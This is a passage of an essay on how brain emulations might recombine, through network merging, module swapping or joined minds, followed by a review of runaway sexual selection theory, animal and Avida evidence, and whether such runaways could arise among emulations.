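Two copies of one scan start with the same list of neurons and connections, so each connection in one copy has a counterpart in the other, although the strengths of the two may have diverged since the copies split. If emulations can grow new connections, as living brains do, some connections will have no counterpart, and there will be more of these the longer the copies have lived apart.

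Two different people share no such list. Their brains have the same large regions in roughly the same places, but most neurons in Ann's brain have no particular counterpart in Ben's. Her memory of a trial is a pattern of strengths spread over many connections, and writing the same strengths into his brain would not give him the memory. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes a talk in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that instances of one artificial network can instantly share what they have learned, but human brains can't because their structures differ. Emulating Ann and Ben would not remove that difference.

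The nearest measured case is the merging of artificial neural networks, which are made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Renumbering the units doesn't change what a network does, so two networks trained from different random starts can do the same job with their units in a different order. Averaging them then blends unrelated units. Networks trained further from one parent mostly keep its order. Gilestro trained three copies of a small language model on different kinds of task and combined their changes. The result got 65% of answers right across all three kinds, against 59% for the best single copy. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, studied networks with no common parent. When they blended two small language models directly, a measure of error rose by up to 4.35 above the originals. When they first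 searched for the best match between the models' parts, it rose by only 0.41. For two image classifiers, matching cut the rise from 1.69 to zero. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, merged a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing. They reordered the units to minimize interference between the two, then added the connection strengths together. The merged network's predictions were close to those from adding up the two classifiers' outputs.

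These results suggest that a shared parent makes merging much easier but isn't necessary. They are weaker evidence about merging strangers' brains, because the networks in each pair had the same design and the same few kinds of unit, whereas two people differ in how many neurons they have and how these are wired. Theus and colleagues also tested a new mixture at every step of their search. With emulations, each mixture would be a mind, and many might be confused or in distress.

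### Merging copies who have grown apart

The simplest recombination would be between two copies from the same clan. Software could compare each copy with the snapshot they both started from, identify the changes, and combine them, either by averaging the two copies or by adding both sets of changes to the snapshot. The table uses invented strengths for three connections, each of which was 0.50 when the lawyers split.

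| What happened since the split | Tax lawyer | Shipping lawyer | Average | Both changes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of them learned something | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Both learned the same thing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| They learned opposite things | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging the copies' connection strengths weakens what only one copy learned, especially when there are many copies. With ten copies, a change found in only one keeps a tenth of its strength. Adding the changes together preserves what only one copy learned but exaggerates what more than one learned. If two copies changed a connection by equal amounts in opposite directions, both methods return it to its original strength, and both lessons are lost.

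Gilestro's experiments suggest that conflicts between what the two copies have learned matter most. When two copies of a language model learned unrelated skills, further training on those skills improved the merged model. When they learned to sort a list in opposite directions if the request didn't specify one, the merged model did worse on such requests than either parent. By analogy, the tax lawyer and the shipping lawyer could probably pool their knowledge of tax and shipping, but they would have more trouble if one had learned to stand firm when a client threatens to leave and the other to give way. In Gilestro's tests, asking both parents the same questions and counting their disagreements predicted the damage moderately well, but the distance between their connection strengths did not. Emulations could question each other in the same way before merging.

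Repeated merging may be riskier than a single merger. In another of Gilestro's experiments, three lineages of a language model each learned six skills, one per generation. Lineages that never merged ended with about 80% of answers right, compared with 27% for those that had to merge with another lineage in every generation. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back gave 66%. Every lineage was going to learn all six skills, so they had little to gain from merging. A clan whose branches learn different things would have more to gain, but would be wise to keep snapshots from before each merger.

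Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suggest a way to stop conflicts from building up. Several streams of thought would run at once on one shared set of connections, so whatever one stream learned would immediately be available to the others. The tax lawyer and the shipping lawyer would then never fully separate, but neither could have an independent mind.

### Swapping modules

Bostrom imagines emulations renting mental modules, which could also go into a new mind. The new mind could take its language from Ann and its arithmetic from Ben, without anyone having to match up the neurons inside either module. Connecting the modules is the obstacle, because Ann's language areas send their signals to particular cells in the rest of her brain, and Ben's brain doesn't have those cells.

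Bostrom thinks that modules might have to be trained before they could communicate with each other. Modules built to a common standard would work with more partners and earn more, which would push people towards standards. There could be several standards, with some modules specialising in translation between them. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) expect something similar of artificial networks that merge repeatedly, because those that drift too far from the rest become impractical to merge. If so, selection would favour compatibility itself, and an emulation with an unusual brain might leave few mixed descendants even if it were excellent at its work.

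It is also unclear whether a module would bring its original owner's desires with it. Sotala and Valpola think that copying part of a brain might transfer memories and skills without all the associated desires, but they list this as an open question. Hanson's objection to Shulman, that values may be mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, applies here too. If it is right, a clan that buys a stranger's negotiating skill may also acquire some of the stranger's desire to win.

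### Joining two minds

Sotala and Valpola's main proposal is to connect two brains without matching them in advance. Their model is the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Cutting it seems to leave two minds in one skull, each with its own knowledge and preferences. They suggest that adding connections between two brains could do the reverse and produce one mind with access to everything both had known. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections. Living brains would need implants far beyond any that exist, but connecting emulations would be a programming problem. A link between neurons in two emulations might be no different from a link between neurons in one.

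The links would be useless at first, because each area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns from experience what its neighbours' signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect joined minds to need at least days to learn this, and more likely months or years, about as long as people take to recover from a brain injury. Fast emulations could do it in hours. Sotala and Valpola also propose a standard interface that each mind would learn once, like a language, and could then use with strangers.

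In one example, two emulations, Albert and Bob, join into a single mind called Albob, who remembers being both of them. If Albert is an economist and Bob a physicist, Albob might notice a connection between the two fields that neither man would have known to ask the other about. Joining might also solve problems of trust, because two people who have become one can't betray each other.

But Albob would be a poor substitute for a child. He would need the hardware of both brains, so if running one brain costs 10 a day, he would cost 20, and to be worth making he would have to earn more than the two men earned in total when separate. He would also inherit everything from both men, including their faults. The one-in-four example depends on making many different offspring and keeping the best, and joining Albert to Bob makes only one. A clan could join them temporarily, hoping that each would keep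 some of the other's knowledge after they were separated. Memories do seem to move between connected parts of a brain. Some mammals sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and the half that slept remembers what happened only after both halves have been awake together. Sotala and Valpola think this approach could work in principle but isn't the best one.

Many minds would refuse to join. Two people who both want to promote communism might discover after joining that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Joining would also expose secrets, including those of friends and clients. An enemy could cheat in a new way by building a deliberately flawed mind and sending it to join a rival group. People who want to remain themselves might let a copy join instead, if the copy agreed. Sotala and Valpola expect that if joined minds did better than separate ones, selection would favour people who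 don't mind losing their separate identity, much as it would favour people who see deletion as forgetting.

### Training a new mind under two parents

Two emulations could also raise a new mind together, as human parents do. Their brains would not need to correspond, because they would teach through speech and example. The pupil could be a child, but it would take far fewer resources to start from a snapshot of a promising young adult and have both parents train her. This is an inference from how snapshots work. Such a pupil would get only her training from the two parents, since her temperament would come from her own past.

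Teaching is slow, and it can dilute rare traits. Suppose Ann uses an unusual negotiating tactic in 10% of her cases and Ben never uses it. A pupil who imitates them equally will use it in 5% of hers. If she and a partner who never uses it train a pupil of their own, the figure falls to 2.5%. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this objection to Darwin's theory in 1867, when many people thought children were an average of their parents. Genes are not diluted this way because a child inherits each one whole or not at all. Gilestro argues that networks trained on the average of several parents' outputs have the same problem Jenkin described. A pupil could avoid it by learning each skill from whichever parent is better at it, but somebody would have to judge who is better, and tests of judgement or kindness are harder to write than tests of arithmetic.

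### Sex or trade

Mixing halves a parent's share in her offspring, which is why Hanson expected copies to be more patient than people. Suppose Ann can make an exact copy whose lineage grows 10% a round, or have a child with Ben whose lineage grows 21% a round because it combines two useful traits. After eight rounds, Ann's half share in the child's lineage will be larger than the copy's whole lineage. If the child's lineage grows only 1% faster than the copy's, this will take 70 rounds. Mixing with a sister reduces Ann's share much less. If two sisters have a relatedness of 0.9, their child is 95% Ann's, so even a modest improvement makes up for the loss almost at once. This is one more reason to expect mixing to begin within clans, although sisters have fewer new traits to offer each other.

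In the 1997 mailing list discussion, Peter McCluskey objected to Hanson's forecast of an asexual future. He pointed out that DNA has always been able to reproduce without sex, but evolved the more resource-intensive sexual method because it produces better adaptation. He saw no reason for this to change permanently and expected only temporary swings while people tried out new ways to reproduce. He also doubted that parents would always care more about a copy than about a child. Somebody with a thousand copies and one child might value a second child more than another copy. The next contributor thought that adaptation through DNA already looked fairly obsolete.

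Hanson replied that two things had changed. Until recently, animals had almost nothing to invest in for the long term except their children, so the greater patience that comes with asexual reproduction brought no benefit. Sex was also almost their only way to pass on information about how to build better animals. People can now exchange ideas, and he expected emulations and artificial minds to trade component designs and knowledge on a vast scale.

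Steve Witham, another participant, objected to Hanson that this was partly a matter of definition. If an offspring's information comes from more than one source, he wrote, "that's sex in my book". On that definition, McCluskey and Hanson both expected mixing to continue. They differed over whether a parent's values would be mixed too, or whether she would copy those exactly and buy the rest. Witham suggested that the only value evolution cares about is reproduction, so everything else would amount to beliefs about how to reproduce, and these would mix. Hanson answered that this depends on whether "genes", in his broad sense, could code directly for a desire to dominate the population in the long run. So far that desire has been too abstract to code for, and living things have had simpler desires that serve the same end.

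Bacteria are a good model of Hanson's forecast. They reproduce by copying themselves and also pick up useful genes from one another. They have done well for billions of years, so McCluskey's argument that sex wins because it adapts better doesn't hold for all life. Sotala and Valpola compare joined minds to bacteria because a mind that cares only about its goals might take in any memory that could be useful, as bacteria take in genes.

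However, trade requires some way to separate what is sold from the seller. If an emulation can learn a legal argument by reading about it, trade is clearly better than having a child. If she wants somebody else's stamina or judgement, she needs a part of that person's brain to fit hers. This is the same matching problem that makes recombination between strangers hard. She may also get some of the seller's values. Hanson's forecast therefore looks stronger for knowledge than for temperament.

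His later view goes beyond trade. In *The Future of Sex*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he expects that within a century or two at most, nobody will make descendants by randomly mixing the features of two parents, just as no firm designs a product by randomly mixing the features of old ones. He expects designers to take components or ideas from many predecessors instead. Anyone free to choose would have little reason to stop at two parents, since the best memory and the best judgement in a population of millions probably belong to different people, and the best negotiator may be someone else again.

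The comparison with firms assumes that designers know roughly what each part does, but in Hanson's account of the first emulations, engineers do not. If they could move parts between minds but not predict the result, they would have to do something closer to breeding, making many mixtures at random, testing them and keeping the best. Random mixing would probably be most useful in that early period, and mostly between copies from the same clan, whose brains still match. As engineers learned what each part did, they could replace more of the random mixing with design.

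## How mate preferences run away: theory and evidence

Anyone who mixes traits with a partner has to choose one, and among animals that choice has produced some very strange bodies. A peacock's tail is heavy and easy for predators to spot, so peacocks would probably live longer without it. Darwin explained such features by sexual selection, which is change that occurs because some individuals get more mates than others. Males may fight over females, or females may prefer certain males. If peahens like long tails, long-tailed males leave more offspring, and tails can get longer over generations even though males die sooner as a result.

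Miller and Todd (1993) write in *Evolutionary wanderlust* that Victorian biologists accepted that males fight over mates but mostly mocked the idea of female choice. Darwin had also not explained why peahens would have such a taste. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher with explaining this for species whose males contribute only sperm. Fisher argued that a female who picks a long-tailed mate tends to have long-tailed sons, and daughters who share her taste. The taste then spreads along with the tail, and the more common it becomes, the more a long tail helps a male attract mates. Fisher thought that both could grow faster and faster, which biologists call a runaway.

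Fisher thought the taste could start with a useful trait. In a passage that *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations* quotes, he suggested that females first noticed "certain conspicuous points which readily attract attention" that came with a small survival advantage. Slightly longer tail feathers, for example, might have helped a bird to fly. Once females preferred them, tails could keep getting longer after the extra length stopped being useful. The theory works the same way in species where males do the choosing.

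### How a taste and a trait become linked

A teaching example from UC Santa Cruz shows the first step of the runaway process. Half the males have long tails, and half the females insist on a long-tailed mate while the other half mate at random. Long-tailed males get all the choosy females and half of the rest, so they average 3/2 mates, compared with 1/2 for short-tailed males.

Suppose each animal carries one tail gene and one taste gene, a child inherits each gene from either parent at random, and the two genes are independent at first. Among the children of those matings, 62.5% have the long-tail gene, up from 50%. The taste gene is no more common than before, because choosy females had no more children than the others. But the two genes are now correlated, since 55% of children with the long-tail gene also have the taste gene, compared with 42% of the rest.

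When these children grow up, the long-tailed males again get more than their share of mates. Many of them carry the taste gene without using it, and they pass it on, so its frequency rises to 51.25%. The taste has spread although it gave no benefit to the females who had it. The two genes don't need to be on the same chromosome, because choosy females rebuild the association that mixing breaks up in every generation.

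Mark Kirkpatrick analysed a two-gene model of this kind in 1982, adding natural selection against the trait. Such a model can't show a full runaway, because tails in it are either long or short and can't get any longer once every male has a long one. Real tails vary continuously and depend on many genes.

### Lande's model

The biologist Russell Lande supplied the model for continuous traits, as Lande (1981), in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*. A simplified version has two averages. One is the males' tail length, *z*, measured from the length that is best for survival, so that *z* = 0 is the ideal tail for staying alive. The other is the females' taste, *y*, which is zero if they don't care and rises as they favour longer tails more strongly. A third number, *w*, is the tolerance of natural selection, and is large if a long tail does little harm. The net selection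 on tails is

*s* = *y* − *z*/*w*

Females push tails longer by *y*, and deaths among long-tailed males push them back by *z*/*w*. In each generation the averages then change by

change in *z* = ½ × *G* × *s*

change in *y* = ½ × *B* × *s*

*G* is the genetic variance of tails, or how much males' tail lengths differ for inherited reasons. *B* is the genetic covariance between tail and taste, which measures how strongly genes for long tails and genes for liking them occur together. The factors of one half appear because each sex shows only one of the two traits, so selection on tails acts only through fathers, who supply half the genes.

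Lande assumed that every female mates and that her taste doesn't affect how long she lives or how many young she has. Selection therefore doesn't act directly on the taste, which evolves only as a side effect of the tail's evolution.

Take *G* = 1 and *w* = 10, with tails at the ideal length (*z* = 0) and a mild taste for longer ones (*y* = 0.5). At first *s* is 0.5, so tails lengthen by 0.25. If *B* is 0.2, the taste rises by 0.05 to 0.55. Natural selection now pushes back by 0.025, which leaves *s* at 0.525, or 5% more than before. If *B* is only 0.05, the taste rises by 0.0125, and *s* comes to 0.4875, or 2.5% less than before. The same percentage applies in every later generation:

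growth of *s* per generation = ½ × (*B* − *G*/*w*)

| Generation | Tail if *B* = 0.05 | Taste if *B* = 0.05 | Tail if *B* = 0.2 | Taste if *B* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.61 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 7.2 | 0.86 | 52 | 11 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.96 | 650 | 131 |

With the weaker link, the tail settles at 10 and the taste at 1, where the effects of female choice and deaths balance. With the stronger link, the taste always grows faster than the harm, so the tail runs away. The threshold between these outcomes is *B*/*G* = 1/*w*. The two populations look much alike for the first ten generations, so someone who saw tails lengthening during that time could not tell whether they would settle or run away.

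The model keeps *G* and *B* constant and makes the harm rise in a straight line. Neither assumption can hold for long, so no real bird will reach a tail length of 650. Very long tails would kill nearly all the males that had them, or the inherited differences that selection works on would run out. The result is best read as a prediction of which way a population moves from a given point and whether it speeds up.

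Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, reviewed the 20 or so models that biologists had then built on Lande's framework. Runaway is possible in every scenario they cover. Mead and Arnold suspect that reaching a stable equilibrium is more common in nature, because it doesn't require such extreme genetic values.

Whether a preference runs away also depends on its kind. A female might always prefer the longer of two tails, have a fixed ideal length, or want a tail somewhat longer than the average male's. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000) found that the first, open-ended kind is particularly prone to runaway, while fixed ideals lead to it only if females differ enormously in what they want. Computer simulations in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* support the second finding, since none of the runs with fixed ideals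 met Lande's conditions for a runaway.

### Why the stable case is arbitrary too

It would be easy to conclude that only runaways produce pointless ornaments. But the resting point in the stable case depends on where the taste began. If tails start at zero and the first taste is *y*₀, they settle at

*z* = *y*₀ ÷ (1/*w* − *B*/*G*)

With *B* = 0.05, a starting taste of 0.5 leads to a tail of 10, a taste of 1 leads to 20, and a taste of −0.5 (a preference for short tails) leads to −10. Survival doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs. The link with taste also enlarges the result. If *B* were zero, a starting taste of 0.5 would not change, and the tail would stop at 5.

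These resting points form a line, *y* = *z*/*w*, and nothing holds a population at any particular place on it. If a storm happens to kill several females with weak tastes, raising the average taste from 1 to 1.1, the population doesn't return to where it was. Instead, tails lengthen to 12 and the taste rises to 1.2, and both stay there until the next accident. This is genetic drift, and it can give two populations that start out identical and then lose contact different ornaments by chance alone. If their tastes differ enough, they will no longer want to mate with each other and may become separate species, which was the subject of Lande's paper. Some biologists argued that drift along the line would be too inefficient to separate species, but later simulations found that it could do so quickly, even in populations with a thousand or more effective breeders.

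Miller and Todd simulated a less stable version. Each of 100 individuals had two traits and an inherited preference for mates who differed from its own parent by a certain distance in a certain direction. At first, all the preferences pointed the same way. After ten generations the population had moved that way, and the preferences had begun to point in different directions. The population then wandered unpredictably. When the researchers added combinations of traits that natural selection favoured, the population often moved towards them but seldom stayed long. However, the researchers had set a minimum strength for preferences, so females could never become indifferent. Chance also had a large influence because there were only 100 individuals.

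Mate preferences are less free to vary in real animals than on Lande's line, because they often come from senses that evolved for other purposes. For example, a bird that finds red berries may notice red males more easily. *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a note to an evolution textbook from CSHL Press, points out that if such a preference has even a slight effect on the female's own survival, the population moves along the line to the preference that is best for females, which generally isn't the one that is best for males. The outcome is then predictable in principle, but the preferred trait still doesn't indicate a male's quality.

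The basic model also treats long and short tails alike, but most animal ornaments are enlarged. *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* extends the model and attributes this to large ornaments attracting attention more effectively.

### Costly signals and good genes

Biologists who doubt that ornaments are arbitrary usually think they carry information. A long tail could be a costly signal, which females can trust because a male without the advertised quality would lose more by displaying it than he gained. Suppose a long tail brings any male enough extra matings to father three more chicks. It also shortens his life, so that a healthy male fathers one fewer chick and a sick male five fewer. Only healthy males end up with more chicks, so a long tail is a reliable sign of health. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed this idea in 1975 as the handicap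 principle.

A female's gain from the information depends on the species. Where fathers feed the young, a healthy mate is useful even if his health is due to luck. Where he contributes only sperm, she gains only if her young inherit some of his health, and choosing a mate for this benefit is called choice for good genes. In Fisher's process, her only gain is that her sons will be attractive, and they may be no healthier than other males. One way to tell the explanations apart is therefore to test whether the daughters of attractive males, as well as the sons, live longer.

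Wherever a taste and an ornament are both heritable and females choose by the ornament, the two become linked, whether or not the ornament also indicates health. Mead and Arnold therefore think that textbooks mislead when they present Fisher's process and good genes as rivals. It is still unclear how much good genes add. Mead and Arnold report an argument by Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton that good genes add little, because the benefit passes through several steps. As an invented example, if the strength of a female's taste has a correlation of 0.3 with her mate's tail length, and tail length has a correlation of 0.3 with inherited vigour, then her taste has a correlation of only about 0.09 with his inherited vigour. David Houle and Alexey Kondrashov replied that a small benefit can be enough, because animals may evolve ways of choosing that hardly reduce their own survival or reproduction.

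### What choosing costs

Lande's assumption that taste is free drew criticism early on. A choosy female spends time comparing males, during which she could be eating or hiding. The effect is easy to see if the model gets a cost that rises with the strength of the taste. Let *H* be the genetic variance in taste, and *k* how steeply the cost rises:

change in *z* = ½ × (*G* × *s* − *B* × *k* × *y*)

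change in *y* = ½ × (*B* × *s* − *H* × *k* × *y*)

Both changes can now be zero only if *y* and *z* are zero, so the line of resting points has shrunk to a single point, where tails are ideal and females are indifferent. With *H* = 0.1 and a small cost of *k* = 0.01, the population that had settled at a tail of 10 slides back very slowly, with its tails halving about every 700 generations. An ornament could therefore last long after the conditions that produced it had gone.

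A cost makes runaway harder but doesn't rule it out. The condition becomes *B* − *H* × *k* > *G*/*w*, so in the example with *B* = 0.2, the cost would have to be a hundred times larger (*k* = 1) to prevent runaway. Hall and colleagues reached the same general conclusion from more flexible assumptions, finding that runaway needs a large enough correlation between females' tastes and the ornaments of the males they mate with.

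Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 how a taste that lowers a female's fitness could persist without a runaway. An ornament takes many genes working well together, so most random mutations that affect it probably make it worse. If mutations shorten the average tail by 0.01 per generation, then in the version of the model where choosiness lowers fitness, the population with *B* = 0.05 settles at a tail of about 10 and a taste of about 1.03, wherever it started. Mutation keeps long tails slightly scarce, so a female who insists on one has sons who do a little better than average, which just offsets the fitness she loses by being choosy. The outcome is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on that loss of fitness and the mutation rate, but tail length still doesn't indicate health.

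In more recent models, the drawback of being choosy is a longer search. Females put a great deal of effort into finding males whose ornaments reflect quality, but the benefit of a purely arbitrary ornament is too small to sustain very long searches. Arbitrary ornaments can still spread alongside informative ones, presumably because a female who is already comparing many males for health loses little by also choosing by colour.

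Fitness costs and other kinds of selection can also keep a population's ornaments changing forever. In several models that Mead and Arnold reviewed, ornaments grow for a long period, shrink for another, and then start growing again. Mead and Arnold suggest that these cycles might help explain why males of closely related species look so different from one another in newts, jumping spiders and some birds.

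### The evidence from animals

Fisher's process predicts that genes for the taste and genes for the ornament become correlated. Some breeding experiments support this. When researchers bred guppies for the males' colour patterns and stalk-eyed flies for the males' very long eyestalks, the females' choices changed too, though nobody had selected the females.

In 2014 Michael Greenfield and colleagues pooled the available estimates across animal species and found that the correlations were often extremely weak and not statistically significant. *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* replied two years later that most of the studies were so small that they would almost always miss a correlation even if there was one.

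A rough calculation makes the reply plausible. A study needs about 780 independent pairs of measurements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1. With 50 families, it would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.39 or more. Genetic correlations are even harder to detect, because each family's genetic value is itself an estimate. In the worked example, with *H* = 0.1, the genetic correlation between taste and tail is 0.16 in the stable population, which would take more than 300 families to detect. In the runaway population it is 0.63, which a modest study ought to detect.

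So weak correlations are better evidence against runaways in progress than against Fisher's process in general. Even their value as evidence against runaways in progress depends on how much harm the ornament does. The threshold correlation in the example is about 0.32, but if natural selection against the ornament were a tenth as strong, it would be 0.03. A real runaway might also have finished long ago and left a weaker correlation behind. *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations* describes another possibility, in which the link between taste and trait comes from animals' social surroundings. If females adjust their choices to the males they have met, taste and trait can escalate together with no genetic correlation at first.

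Evidence for good genes is not strong either. A 1999 analysis of 22 species found that the offspring of attractive fathers survived slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.122, which accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in survival. *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"* combined 90 studies of 55 species. It found that attractiveness was heritable, as Fisher's process requires, but was not associated with the traits most directly tied to survival and reproduction. Attractiveness was associated with better physical condition and immune defences. The title is a fair summary, but heritable attractiveness alone doesn't separate the theories, because it would also be expected if attractive males had good genes.

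The ornithologist Richard Prum proposes that biologists start from Darwin's view and treat arbitrary taste, as in the models of Lande and Kirkpatrick, as the null hypothesis. He objects that many of them assume an ornament must indicate some quality. If they find no evidence for one quality, they look for another, so no result could persuade them that the ornament is merely beautiful. Under his proposal, someone who believes that a tail indicates health would have to show it.

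Testing against Prum's null is useful, especially since Fisher's process operates alongside every other explanation. But failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't confirm it. If a study of 50 families finds no link between tails and health, the tail might be arbitrary, or the correlation might be as weak as 0.122, which so small a study would probably miss. Testing the null properly also requires estimating quantities such as *G*, *B* and the cost of choosing, which few researchers have measured in any species. Prum's proposal is more persuasive as advice about the burden of proof than as evidence that most animal beauty is arbitrary.

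### Mate choice among digital organisms

Computer populations avoid some of these problems, because researchers can measure every individual and run the same history many times. Chandler, Ofria and Dworkin (2012), in *Runaway Sexual Selection Leads to Good Genes*, used Avida, a world where self-copying programs compete for space and processor time and earn extra time by solving logic problems. Clune and colleagues watched altruism evolve among similar programs. The researchers added two sexes, a display that males could enlarge by running an instruction, and another instruction that made females prefer males with larger displays. Females could choose among several males at once, and they saw each display with some random error.

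Each population started with one male and one female who did nothing but reproduce, and grew to at most 3,600. Every program was 200 instructions long, and a child differed from its parents by half a mutation on average. Each condition had 20 populations, and each population ran for between 8,000 and 45,000 generations. Choosing a mate took a female 0, 50 or 200 units of processor time, depending on the condition. Chandler and colleagues ran everything in two environments, one of which offered more ways of gaining processor time.

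The test for runaway compared populations in which both the display and the preference could evolve with two sets of controls. In one, females could evolve a preference, but all males had a display of zero. In the other, males could evolve displays, but females mated at random. Choosy females became significantly more common when displays could evolve, and displays became significantly larger when females could choose. Preference and display therefore promoted each other, as Fisher's process requires. High costs reduced the number of choosy females. In a separate test, females could choose males directly by how much processor time each male had earned, which is a reliable sign of quality. That preference also spread, as the good-genes theory predicts, unless it was too costly.

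More surprisingly, even when displays began with no connection to quality, males with larger displays ended up better at surviving and earning processor time. To see whether females gained by choosing such males, the researchers produced 10,000 offspring from random pairings in each evolved population. Males with larger displays had fitter offspring, and the relationship was stronger than in the controls, where females had mated at random.

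The relationship between display and fitness evolved even after the researchers had largely removed the obvious explanation, costly signalling. Enlarging a display had meant running the same instruction repeatedly, which took time, so they replaced that instruction with one that could set the display to any number in almost no time. When they inserted random mutations into evolved males, the mutations that harmed a male's fitness tended to shrink his display as well, which suggests that the two had come to depend on some of the same code. Chandler and colleagues think this happened because a preference for a display that happens to go with fitness brings both attractive sons and healthy offspring, and so spreads more than other preferences. Fisher had expected the useful connection to come before the runaway, but in these populations the runaway mostly came first.

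The experiment is good evidence that Fisher's process and good genes can reinforce each other, but it probably exaggerates how easily a preference arises. One mutation almost anywhere in a female's code could make her choosy, and choosy females were fairly common even in controls where all the males were identical. The programs also swapped only one stretch of code at each mating. Chandler and colleagues expect that more thorough mixing would slow a runaway, because it would break up the association between preference and display more often.

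Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015), in *Context matters*, used Avida to ask the opposite question of when a population loses its signals. Their starting programs already had one instruction for sending a mating signal and another for receiving it. A receiver remembered the last eight signals and picked the sender that was best at earning processor time. The researchers fixed the strength of this preference at 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0%, and the maximum population at five sizes from about 340 to 7,140. They placed the two instructions either side by side or as far apart as possible, and either required a signal for mating or made it optional. They ran 50 populations of each combination for about 700 generations.

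Substantial signal loss happened only where the preference was zero. Among populations with some preference, its strength made no significant difference, so a preference of 25% preserved signals about as well as one of 100%. Where signals were optional and nobody preferred them, small populations were especially likely to lose them, since nothing opposed drift. Population size otherwise had little effect. Keeping the two instructions close together helped preserve signals only when mating required them. Populations that needed signals to mate but had no preference for any died out quickly, because receivers could not identify a partner.

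In Lande's terms, Weigel and colleagues held *y* constant, so the taste could neither escalate nor fade. Their result supports a narrower part of the theory, that even a weak taste can maintain a display against mutation and drift. Signals were also either present or absent, which may be why stronger preferences added nothing. And because receivers chose by earning power, the signals carried useful information from the start. The experiment could not show whether a weak taste for something useless would have lasted as well if the taste had been free to drift.

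## Whether mate choice among emulations could run away

Lande's runaway process depends on four conditions, any of which might not hold for emulations. New minds would need more than one parent. The parents would have to choose each other partly by taste. Their descendants would have to inherit both the taste and the trait it favours, so that when the trait spreads, the taste spreads too. And the trait would have to do little harm to those who have it, or natural selection would soon stop the runaway.

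### Love without offspring

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to reproduce by exact copying, which does not meet the first condition. Sex would then be optional, and some emulations might suppress their desire for it, with an effect like castration. He still assumes that most would want lovers and long-term partners, arguing that the desire for a partner is a deep part of human nature and that even eunuchs often wanted to marry. He admits that a world without such desire would be harder to analyse, so the assumption is partly a convenience.

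Desire alone can't produce a runaway. Ann may fall for Ben's voice, but if both of them reproduce by copying, no descendant combines her taste with his voice, and her love doesn't directly bring him more copies. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams at once, so a pleasant voice might bring Ben more copies by getting him onto more teams. But this only changes how common copies of each scanned person are. Apart from what copies learn later, no voice would be more extreme than the most extreme one among the people scanned. In animals, however, parents with different genes for long tails can have a son whose tail is longer than any before it.

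Mixing would probably begin within clans, whose members differ little. If the inherited variation among them is a tenth of that among strangers, *G* and *B* both fall to a tenth. Their ratio stays the same, so the threshold for a runaway doesn't change, but evolution would be ten times slower. In the earlier example with *w* = 10 and *B* = 0.2, the pressure for longer tails would grow by 0.5% a generation instead of 5%.

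### Audits and courtship

Bostrom came to this subject with a different worry. He wanted to know whether display might save the pleasures that competition threatens. If dancing, jokes and poetry show others that a mind is healthy or rich, future minds might keep them even if they had no other use. He finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons to doubt it:

- Much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, and advanced minds may reproduce asexually, as copied emulations would.
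- There may be better ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits and Rolex watches, and auditors might one day inspect a client's mind directly. Faking such a certificate would still be difficult, but honest people could get one without spending much.
- Some displays are simply waste. At the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of wealth in public. Future signals might be as lovely as a nightingale's song or as dull as a toad's croak.

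The first two doubts are about whether a runaway could happen, and the third is about whether anyone should want one. The second doubt is weaker against Fisher's process than against costly signals. An audit can show Ann whether Ben is a good lawyer, so he no longer needs an expensive suit to prove it. But she may still like his voice, and Fisher's process requires only that she and others like it.

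Hanson is less confident that auditors could see so much. In *The Future of Sex*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he expects two-parent reproduction to disappear but courtship to survive as a way to choose allies. He argues that most complex minds have no single place where an inspector could read off their abilities and loyalties. These show best in behaviour, so anyone choosing a long-term ally has to test people and watch how they respond. Humans already do this in courtship by flirting, teasing, accusing and gradually committing. Hanson expects our descendants to adapt lust, romance and jealousy to choosing teammates, and to keep the distinction between a fling and true love. They might also keep something like male and female roles, in which some pursue while others evaluate.

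Readers of the post on Overcoming Bias objected that people already have close and reliable allies without having sex with them. One added that once sex has nothing to do with reproduction, our successors could replace it, and would have unlimited time to work out how. Hanson answered that people already use the faculties evolved for mating in other ways to some extent, and that nobody would throw away so much accumulated design. That seems right for early emulations, since their engineers couldn't build anything better, but it is much less convincing for the distant future.

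If courtship survived as a way to choose allies, the choice of allies might itself run away. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* argues that something like this happened to our ancestors. People who displayed honesty, reliability and generosity attracted better partners, which favoured stronger displays and more careful choosers, and each reinforced the other. The article proposes this scenario but doesn't test it. The displays it describes are mostly useful to the person choosing, so such a process might make emulations extravagantly loyal to their teams but wouldn't easily explain useless ornaments.

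### Inheriting the taste with the trait

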